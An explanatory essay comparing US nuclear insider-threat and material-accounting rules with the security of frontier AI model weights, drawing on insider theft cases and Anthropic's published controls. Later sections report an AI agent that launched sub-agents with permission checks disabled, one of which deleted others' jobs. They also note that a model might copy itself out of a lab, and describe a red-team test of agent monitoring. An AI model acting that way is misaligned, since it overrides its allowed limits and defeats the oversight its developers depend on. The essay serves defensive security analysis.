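# What nuclear insider-threat and material accounting rules offer for securing AI model weights

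## What is being guarded, and from whom?

Governments that own plutonium and highly enriched uranium have to protect them from both outsiders and their own workers. Guards and walls deal with outsiders. For workers, the United States developed separate rules that control who may come near the material, forbid people to work on it alone, and require sites to keep measured accounts of it. AI companies now have a similar worry about the files that hold their trained models. Anyone who obtains such a file can run the model, and some of the people best placed to take it are employees. Whether the nuclear rules can help depends first on how the two assets compare and on who counts as an insider.

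### Model weights

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts its training data well. The program that computes with them is short by comparison. The usual starting point on their security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND put the size of a frontier model, one that equals or beats the best of its day, in the terabytes and expected it to grow substantially. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive and take nearly four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line.

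RAND considers the weights' large size an advantage for the defender, since a large transfer is easier to detect or block than a small one. Know-how is much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on the ideas behind the models, points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of those ideas. Weights, by contrast, form a single file that people can lock up and count, and the nuclear comparison would hardly apply without that.

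The file has to exist in many copies, though. The training cluster holds the weights while they are still changing, and engineers save snapshots so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. Serving machines hold finished copies to answer customers. Researchers load the model to train it further or to study how it works internally, and backups add more copies. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and "on-premises" deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Cloud partners that host a model hold copies too. In *Security*, a talk on the site of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker adds researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects companies to pull those copies back into the data centre. One poorly secured copy can defeat the protection of all the others, so RAND counts extra,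 less secure copies as a separate attack route.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, not counting the research behind them. Running a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. The owner's monitoring runs on the owner's servers, so nobody sees what the thief uses the model for. The weights may also be becoming more valuable. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading labs, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from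 automating AI research, which gives rival states a strong reason to steal them.

### Special nuclear material

In US law, special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, which fission readily. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian sites, grades this material by its potential for use in a weapon. The NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material* lists three grades of strategic significance, Category I (high), Category II (moderate), and Category III (low), with the most stringent rules for Category I. According to the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*, Category I starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more.

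Sites may hold a mixture, so the NRC needs an exchange rate. The one in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compendium of US agency rules, is

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Category I starts at five formula kilograms, or 5,000 formula grams. Each kilogram of plutonium counts as 2.5 formula kilograms and each kilogram of uranium-235 counts as one, so two kilograms of plutonium or five kilograms of uranium-235 reach the threshold. A vault with 1.2 kilograms of plutonium and 2 kilograms of uranium-235 also reaches it, since 2.5 × 1.2 + 2 = 5, although either lot alone would only be Category II.

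Category II begins above 1 kilogram of uranium-235 at that enrichment, or above half a kilogram of plutonium or uranium-233. Category III begins above 15 grams. Uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, which includes ordinary reactor fuel, never rises above Category III, however much a site holds. The NRC's accounting rules also treat separately any sealed item of 50 kilograms or more that one person could not carry off inconspicuously, for much the same reason that RAND considers terabytes.

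Three US authorities share responsibility for nuclear security. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons complex, including laboratories such as Los Alamos, and certifies people there every year under its Human Reliability Program. The NRC writes the rules for the sites it licenses, such as power reactors and fuel plants. The military protects the weapons in its custody and has a Personnel Reliability Program for the people who handle them.

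The same basic tools recur across these regimes. A reliability programme certifies people before they may work with the material and keeps checking them afterwards. A two-person rule requires two authorised people for sensitive work, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. Material accounting compares the amount of material in a site's records with the amount its staff can measure, and the gap, called the inventory difference, is the warning sign.

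The NRC's rules are changing, which matters to anyone who wants to borrow from them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, with final rules due within eighteen months. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the security part of that revision, was proposed in June. It would replace many prescriptive rules with performance-based ones and lower the rate of random drug tests for most employees at licensed sites. The agency expects this to save industry a net $557 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. The proposal mainly targets the rules on fitness for duty, physical protection, spent fuel storage and classified information, not the accounting rules that define the formula kilogram.

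### Who counts as an insider

*NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper on the systems that command nuclear weapons, cites a survey that found 42 different definitions of "insider" and "insider threat". The one that best suits a comparison with AI companies comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear agency. Its 2020 guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, defines an insider as a person with authorised access to nuclear material, to the sites and activities around it or to sensitive information, who could commit a harmful act or make one easier for someone else.

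An insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider. *Access* is permission to enter places, handle equipment or log in to systems, including remotely. *Authority* is the power to carry out operations and direct other staff. *Knowledge* is an understanding of how the site works, especially its protections. One of the three can be enough. The IAEA's example is a manager at headquarters who has little physical access to the plant but could issue a counterfeit delivery order. At an AI company, an engineer whose account can read the weights has access, an executive who can approve a copy for a partner has authority, and a member of the security team who knows which logs nobody reads has knowledge. The IAEA also counts vendors, contractors, first responders and visiting inspectors as potential insiders. An AI company that rents its data centres would likewise have many potential insiders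 outside its own staff.

The IAEA distinguishes passive insiders, who only hand over information, from active ones, who might open doors, disable alarms or take the material. Some active insiders would use force. The IAEA judges that the non-violent ones will risk the act being noticed but will probably stop if they seem likely to be identified. If that is right, a log that ties every action to a person should deter people who would not be deterred by an alarm that doesn't identify them. Insiders can also choose when to act and spread a theft over time. The IAEA warns of thefts in small amounts, each below what the site's instruments can detect, and of thieves who collect lower-category material until it adds up to a higher category, as in the vault above.

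A coerced insider, such as someone being blackmailed, may do exactly the same things, but a background check may have had nothing to find when the person was hired. How often coercion happens is hard to know. Schouten reports a Defense Department study of American espionage cases in which it accounted for only a small percentage between 1990 and 2007. In those years 57 percent of the spies acted from divided loyalties and 22 percent from disgruntlement, while 7 percent spied for money alone, down from 74 percent in the 1980s. These shares may mislead because they include only spies who were caught. By contrast, a 1990 report for the Department of Energy on 62 insider crimes in other industries found that most were committed for money. Model weights have commercial value and also attract foreign states, so it seems unwise to assume that either money or divided loyalties will be the main motive.

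An unwitting insider has no motive. The IAEA uses the term for a person whom an adversary exploits without their knowledge, typically through a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. Schouten also includes careless or impaired staff who break the rules without an adversary's involvement, and thinks they are probably more common at nuclear sites than malicious insiders. Screening for loyalty does little to reduce the risk from either group.

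Thiergart and colleagues add a threat that the nuclear guides never had to consider, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They call this a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it because, they argue, defences against hostile states overlap substantially with those it would require. The IAEA defines an insider as an individual, but a model working inside a lab's systems could well have what the IAEA means by access and knowledge, and perhaps some authority.

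### RAND's security levels

AI companies and their critics mostly discuss protection in terms of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, including bribery and extortion. It defined each level by the attacker that level should hold off.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
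|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
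| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND makes more cautious claims about the higher levels. It says an SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

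RAND first includes insiders at SL3, although it says they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies, but an employee whom a major intelligence service has recruited or planted is part of a much stronger operation, and by RAND's logic calls for SL4 or SL5. So "secure against insiders" can mean quite different things depending on who, if anyone, is backing the insider.

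RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder one of the most capable states. RAND describes its benchmarks as a rough aid to calibration, not a complete standard.

RAND's levels also serve a different purpose from the nuclear categories they resemble. A nuclear category grades the asset, so five formula kilograms require the strictest protection. Nuclear regulators use a separate description of the adversaries a site must be able to withstand, called the design basis threat, and RAND's levels correspond to that. RAND sets no threshold at which a model needs SL3 or SL5, and points instead to the safety policies in which companies match protection to a model's capabilities. Under those policies, companies grade their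 own models, whereas at a licensed nuclear site grading is the regulator's job.

### Stolen material goes missing, copied weights do not

Material accounting is the hardest of the three nuclear tools to apply to model weights, because it detects theft by finding that material is missing. If somebody takes 2 kilograms of plutonium from a vault, a careful enough measurement will show the loss. But copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged and the company's products working as before, so an inventory of the original would find nothing wrong.

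Copying also changes what can be done after a theft. The IAEA says a site should be ready to locate and recover stolen material, which makes sense because a given piece of metal can only be in one place. Finding a thief's copy of a model proves little, since there may be others. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a leak of Meta's language model in 2023 and one at the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies still had their models but could not get back the copies people had downloaded.

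## What have insiders done at nuclear sites and AI companies?

An insider stole the material or helped in every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) by the nuclear security specialists Bunn and Sagan. In the remaining thefts, material turned up that no site had noticed losing, and they think insiders took that too. *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), a fact sheet from the US agency that runs the nuclear weapons complex, makes the weaker claim that insiders were involved in "almost all known cases". Insiders also do much of the sabotage. Bunn and Sagan cite a Nuclear Regulatory Commission count of 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 American reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of which the commission attributed to insiders.

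The finding covers only discovered thefts, and it doesn't give the odds that any particular employee will steal. It may also apply poorly to AI companies. A thief has to carry uranium out of a site, so an outsider nearly always needs inside help, whereas a hacker can reach model weights over a network. Insiders could well account for a smaller share of weight thefts than of uranium thefts.

### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

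Nuclear operators routinely share reports of accidents, but Bunn and Sagan found no comparable sharing for security incidents. They therefore also looked outside the industry, at spies, bodyguards and bank robbers, and drew ten lessons about mistakes that managers should stop making.

Managers tend to think that disloyal people work somewhere else. In 1984, after ordering an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi refused to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter because doing so would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of them killed her that October. Managers also trust background checks too much. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his lie-detector tests, and no check can detect a crime the employee hasn't thought of yet. *Insider Threat* (Edwards, Scott and Rodger, 2018), a paper from Britain's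 National Nuclear Laboratory, also warns against relying too heavily on vetting.

Colleagues often ignore warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Yet every formal evaluation of him was positive, partly because removing an officer was so much trouble. Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, although the rules required them to.

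Sites also tend to plan for one insider at a time. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons plants tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a conspiracy as highly credible. Bunn and Sagan use the 2004 robbery of Northern Bank in Belfast to show the limits of background checks, but it also shows the limits of the two-person rule. The bank required two managers to open its vault together, so the robbers kidnapped the families of two managers and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but he was acquitted.

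No single device is enough either. Researchers who tested 120 types of tamper-indicating seal defeated every one, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection detecting it. Insiders also learn how the protections work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database for his name to check whether he was under investigation.

The cases on security culture and rule-breaking come from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that stores US weapons uranium. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and were hammering on the wall of the uranium store before anyone responded. A new detection system had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently stopped checking them. Some years earlier, the contractor that supplied the guards had been telling them up to three weeks ahead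 which buildings a mock attack would target. The contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in these exercises.

Some insiders do not intend serious harm. Bunn and Sagan think that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to revive interest in anthrax defence. Wen Ho Lee, by his own account, took highly classified information home from Los Alamos as a backup for later consulting work.

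The last lesson is to prepare for prevention to fail. In 2010 a Japanese prefecture wanted to rehearse for an earthquake followed by a nuclear accident. The regulator thought this would worry residents, so the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead. The Fukushima disaster happened the following year.

Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because something had gone wrong in each, so they can't tell a manager how common such failures are.

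### Thefts and sabotage at nuclear sites

Leonid Smirnov had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, where he weighed out highly enriched uranium for other teams and kept the records. In 1992 inflation wiped out the value of his pay. Between May and September he stole 1,538 grams of the uranium, taking 50 to 70 grams at a time while colleagues were on smoking breaks. In a 1996 Frontline interview, mistakenly titled *Yuri Smirnov*, he said he had hoped to get $500 for it at most, enough for a new fridge and stove.

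Luch's accounting system allowed for processing losses of about 3 percent, and Smirnov kept his thefts within that allowance. He could work alone, nobody searched his bag, the exits had no radiation detectors, and the institute never noticed the thefts. Police found the uranium by accident when they arrested Smirnov at the railway station alongside three neighbours whom they suspected of stealing batteries. Noelle Camp of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, judges in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that a two-person rule, together with a better security culture and physical protection, would probably have helped to detect or prevent the theft. On the NRC's scale, each vial held Category III material and the whole hoard reached Category II, but the laboratory he stole from routinely handled Category I quantities.

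Hobbs and Moran's *Insider Threats* (2015), a teaching handbook from King's College London, gives the fullest account of an American case. David Learned Dale was a temporary contractor at General Electric's fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. One Friday night in January 1979, he showed a driving licence that looked like a permanent employee's badge at the checkpoint, and the guards didn't look at it closely. He then went through a door whose lock had failed and drove away with two cans of low-enriched uranium.

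Nobody at the plant knew about the theft until Monday, when the manager found a letter demanding $100,000, with a sample of the powder and the cans' serial numbers. He then checked and found the cans missing. The FBI compared the handwriting with notes that employees had written to management and arrested Dale within days. The cans were in a field three miles away. The material was far below weapons grade, but the search closed the plant for two days and reportedly cost General Electric $1 million.

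A saboteur only needs to get in. Rodney Wilkinson, an opponent of apartheid who had deserted from the South African army, worked at the Koeberg nuclear power plant near Cape Town while it was under construction. The plant doesn't seem to have vetted its staff. He stole the site plans and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement, which persuaded him to attack the plant himself. By then he had a second temporary job there, as a safety officer. The perimeter and the main building each had a checkpoint. He rehearsed by smuggling in bottles of spirits, and a guard caught him at least once but let him off with a warning.

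In December 1982 Wilkinson carried in four mines, one at a time, and set them to explode on a weekend, before the reactors held any fuel. Management had already identified mid-December as a likely time for an ANC attack. The explosions revealed the sabotage, and the ANC claimed responsibility, but Wilkinson had fled the country. He received amnesty in 1999. The damage delayed the plant by eighteen months. Hobbs and Moran put the cost at $50 million. Camp put it at 500 million rand, nearly ten times as much at the exchange rate of the time, so at least one figure must be badly wrong.

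Much less is known about Doel 4, a Belgian reactor. In August 2014 somebody opened an emergency valve, which drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine, and then hid the act. The turbine was wrecked and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, list failures of access control, training and the two-person rule, but only as assumptions, because investigators never identified the culprit. Suspicion has fallen on a disgruntled employee and on Islamic extremists. The evidence pointing to extremists is thin, since the footage police found in a suspected militant's flat was of a different Belgian nuclear site.

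Camp and Williams compare seven nuclear cases, and a protective measure worked as intended in only one. In 2009 Alex Maestas, a technician at Los Alamos, tried to leave the plutonium facility with a piece of contaminated gold worth about $2,000, and a radiation monitor set off an alarm. For model weights, a cap on outgoing data could serve a similar purpose.

In the nuclear case that most resembles a theft of weights, an insider took information and no equipment went missing. In 1974 a Dutch engineering firm lent Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, to the Almelo enrichment plant for sixteen days to translate secret designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Khan's clearance didn't cover this work. He took original documents home, and staff saw him making notes in restricted areas, where he was supposed to have an escort but nobody enforced the rule. A colleague reported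 him three times, but this didn't lead to an official investigation. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 and used the designs in Pakistan's weapons programme. His network later supplied Libya, North Korea and Iran.

### Cases at AI companies

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, about six times that month near the room, which he was not authorized to use. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. The company reported the device to the FBI and fired him, and agents arrested him on 9 October. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he pleaded not guilty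 on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He allegedly recorded conversations instead. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Many of the files may contain trade secrets. If the prosecutors' account is right, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed, and better protection of the weights would not have prevented it. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, his home country.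 Prosecutors reply that their investigation isn't finished. Jury selection should begin on 20 January 2027.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A grand jury had indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, and prosecutors later added charges. According to the indictment, he copied more than 500 confidential files from Google's network to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. The files were mostly about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

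Most of the spies and nuclear insiders in Camp and Williams's comparison also used access their jobs gave them. Camp and Williams conclude that security programmes that look for unusual behaviour will probably miss such people.

Departing employees who take files with them are a more ordinary worry. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. This is an employer's civil claim against someone joining a competitor, so it deserves less weight than a conviction.

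None of these is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a lab employee. The closest cases are two leaks that RAND lists. Meta had shared its 2023 model with approved researchers before a copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer for the 2024 leak. A lab that screens only its own staff would miss outsiders who are given access to the weights.

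### Which nuclear tools could have caught them?

There is too little evidence for statistics. Camp and Williams found that money was the motive in five of their seven nuclear cases, but three of those five followed pay cuts after the Soviet collapse, so the pattern may reflect Russia in the 1990s more than insiders in general. Cases that nobody discovered are also missing from the record, and Smirnov's was discovered by luck. Potter and Sokova (2002), who tracked nuclear smuggling from the former Soviet Union, saw enough of a problem with the data's reliability to propose improvements. The public learns about insiders at AI companies mainly from court cases and the press. A company might not know that someone had copied its weights, and if it knew, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has copied weights.

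The right-hand column below is a judgement in hindsight and assumes that staff would have followed the rules, which they didn't at Almelo.

| Case | Motive | Which tool could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, 1979 | Money | Two-person rule at the uranium store; accounting, but only after the theft |
| Luch, 1992 | Money | Two-person rule; accounting, with a tighter loss limit and someone else keeping the books |
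| Koeberg, 1982 | Opposition to apartheid | Screening before hiring; two-person rule inside the reactor building |
| Doel 4, 2014 | Unknown | Two-person rule, unless the second person was an accomplice |
| Almelo, 1974–75 | Loyalty to Pakistan | Screening, if managers had acted on the reports; document accounts for the originals, but not for his notes |
| Los Alamos, 2009 | Money | None needed: a radiation monitor caught it |
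| Google, 2022–23 | Business ties in China | Screening, if it had uncovered the outside work |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Not established | Possibly screening; neither of the other tools covers a hidden microphone |

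## How do AI labs protect model weights now?

AI companies already use some of the tools that nuclear sites rely on, mostly under rules they write themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists its main controls, so readers can compare them with nuclear practice. Other companies may do more or less.

### Anthropic's ten controls

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it said included more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 applies to models that could seriously help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic used to publish a list of the controls each of its levels required, but dropped the lists as too rigid, much as the NRC now proposes to do with many of its own rules.

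Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ten notable controls on weights. Four make a stolen password less useful. According to the report, staff log in with hardware keys, only approved company devices can sign in to systems that hold weights, users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations. Two more contain an intruder who gets in anyway. Employees' devices run only pre-approved software, and barriers separate the more sensitive parts of the network from the rest.

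These six would do little to stop an engineer with permission to be there, working at her own desk and on her own laptop. The other four might stop her. A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights, which is a form of the two-person rule. Limits on outgoing traffic slow any large transfer. Cloud settings prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and software searches central logs for unusual activity.

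Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work. The February list gives no figure for the traffic limit, and Anthropic blacked out part of the entry on second-person approval. The next risk report, in August, listed the same ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redactions are reasonable because a list of exceptions would help a thief, but they mean readers can't tell whether, for example, the second approval applies to everyone. Nuclear sites also keep their security plans secret, but a regulator reads them.

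Staff screening isn't among the ten controls. Anthropic may well screen its employees, but it doesn't present screening as one of the main protections for weights, while nuclear sites treat it as the first protection. The February report does mention clearances for users of Claude Gov, the version for national security work, who need at least a Secret clearance and have to work on accredited government networks.

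### Who can reach the weights

Every person who can read the weights adds to the risk. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the 2024 report on weight security, put numbers on this in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). He doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees whom they are at least 98 percent sure would never steal the weights. Suppose one does, and gives all 50 full access. If each person is trustworthy with probability *p*, and the *n* people are independent of one another, then

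chance of at least one leak = 1 − pⁿ

With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 50, the chance that at least one person is untrustworthy is about 64 percent. Cutting the group to ten lowers it to 18 percent, even if each person is no more trustworthy than before. Keeping all 50 and raising *p* to 0.999 would lower it to 5 percent, but it is hard to imagine a background check that could justify that much confidence.

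The 98 percent is Nevo's guess at how sure a manager could be about an employee. Being 2 percent unsure about someone is also different from expecting a 2 percent chance that they will steal and succeed. The calculation leaves out any control that would stop a person who tried. It still explains why the number of people with access matters so much, though companies unfortunately treat that number as a minor detail.

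In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, because its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, lists the results. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access stays on, unlike permission granted for a single task. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts had standing access before or after the change.

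Anthropic's February report says ASL-3 protects against most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that use novel attacks. A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition is based on access, not skill, so it includes a junior engineer who works on the training cluster.

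The ASL-3 definition excludes people who already have access, the group that nuclear rules address first. RAND's SL3 covers them at least in part, so ASL-3 is a weaker commitment than SL3 on insiders. Anthropic's second-person approval and traffic limits still hinder insiders, but the company doesn't claim that these measures would be enough to stop them.

### What Anthropic's monitoring misses

Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents, which the SL5 draft counts as an insider threat. In February, a second AI model was checking at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that agents carried out for more than 90 percent of employees, and it flagged around 10,000 items a week. Another model discarded the common false alarms, software summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The remaining employees had opted out, some because they worked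 with private user data.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that shows why these gaps matter. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the logs nor the automatic monitors covered this employee's use of AI. The agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It found out about the deletion because the jobs were missing. If an agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have gone missing, and only the cluster's other controls could have caught it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents.

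In a second incident, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including one that Anthropic had not released. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the access and says they did not reach any weights. The contractors were insiders by the IAEA's definition.

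A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This tested whether the company would notice a misbehaving AI, not whether a human employee could get a copy of the weights out. Testing the latter would be closer to the mock attacks that nuclear sites have to undergo.

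The table gives Anthropic's published position on the six points that matter most for a comparison with nuclear sites. A "claim" is something the company says it already does, and a "goal" is a public target it has set itself.

| Point | What Anthropic has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with access | Fewer accounts with standing access since April 2026; no figure | Claim |
| Staff screening | Not among the ten listed controls | |
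| Dual authorization | A second employee approves requests for access to weights | Claim, partly redacted |
| Outbound limits | Caps on transfer rates; clusters block outbound traffic by default | Claim |
| Records of copies | Central records of all critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 | Goal |
| Outside testing | METR's test of the monitoring of AI agents, early 2026 | Claim |

The entry on records matches only loosely. Anthropic plans to log what people and AI models do and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, which is different from keeping a list of every copy of the weights.

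### Anthropic's plans and the delayed training run

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, sets 1 July 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of its internal systems. The October update added the physical security of data centres to this goal because Anthropic is now building more of its own. The roadmap also includes experiments with extreme security, in which Anthropic built prototype environments isolated from outside networks and ran some of its normal work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it was planning to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", although the prototypes had not dealt with physical security to the same standard.

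These dates look late given Anthropic's own forecast. According to the roadmap, it is plausible that AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. For that stage, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It also recommends controls strong enough that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, a much stricter standard than one that leaves everyone with access to the weights out of scope.

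Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry but doesn't commit to reaching it alone. It promises to follow more of its recommendations if it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This argument is only partly convincing for the theft of weights. If a thief could steal an equally good model from a competitor, one company's extra security would achieve little. But a thief who wants the most capable model has to steal it from the company that has it, so that company's security still matters.

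On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, will begin in January instead of November so that the company can improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said it would last longer than six weeks "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address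 security*).

Delaying a flagship model is expensive, so the delay is better evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously than another list of controls would be. Six weeks is short, though, for a company that expects its hardening to take until July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but it still decides for itself when its security is good enough.

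### Where other companies stand on RAND's scale

The best-informed public estimate of the industry's security is 18 months old. In a May 2025 talk published as *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who led the writing of the SL5 draft, said she thought most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought some very advanced labs might be starting on parts of SL4, and others were far behind. This was her personal impression from working with the companies, and she didn't say which lab was at which level. Labs' security and attackers' abilities could both have changed a lot since then.

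According to the blog commentary, Anthropic's August 2026 report makes the broader claim that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks. If so, every lab falls short of SL5 and probably of SL4. Anthropic knows only a limited amount about its competitors' security and has an interest in not looking worse than they do. Still, the claim fits Thiergart's estimate, and a company gains little by admitting that a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights.

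Other companies' published frameworks mostly say what protection a model should get at a given level of capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) tied stronger security to its own capability levels, "High" and "Critical". In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict a model to a small number of experts if it crossed the company's most dangerous threshold. In August 2025, xAI said its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, which is roughly what Anthropic claims for ASL-3.

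Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the 2025 texts show how the companies approached the problem but may not describe what they promise today. Of these four statements, only xAI's was about protection already in place.

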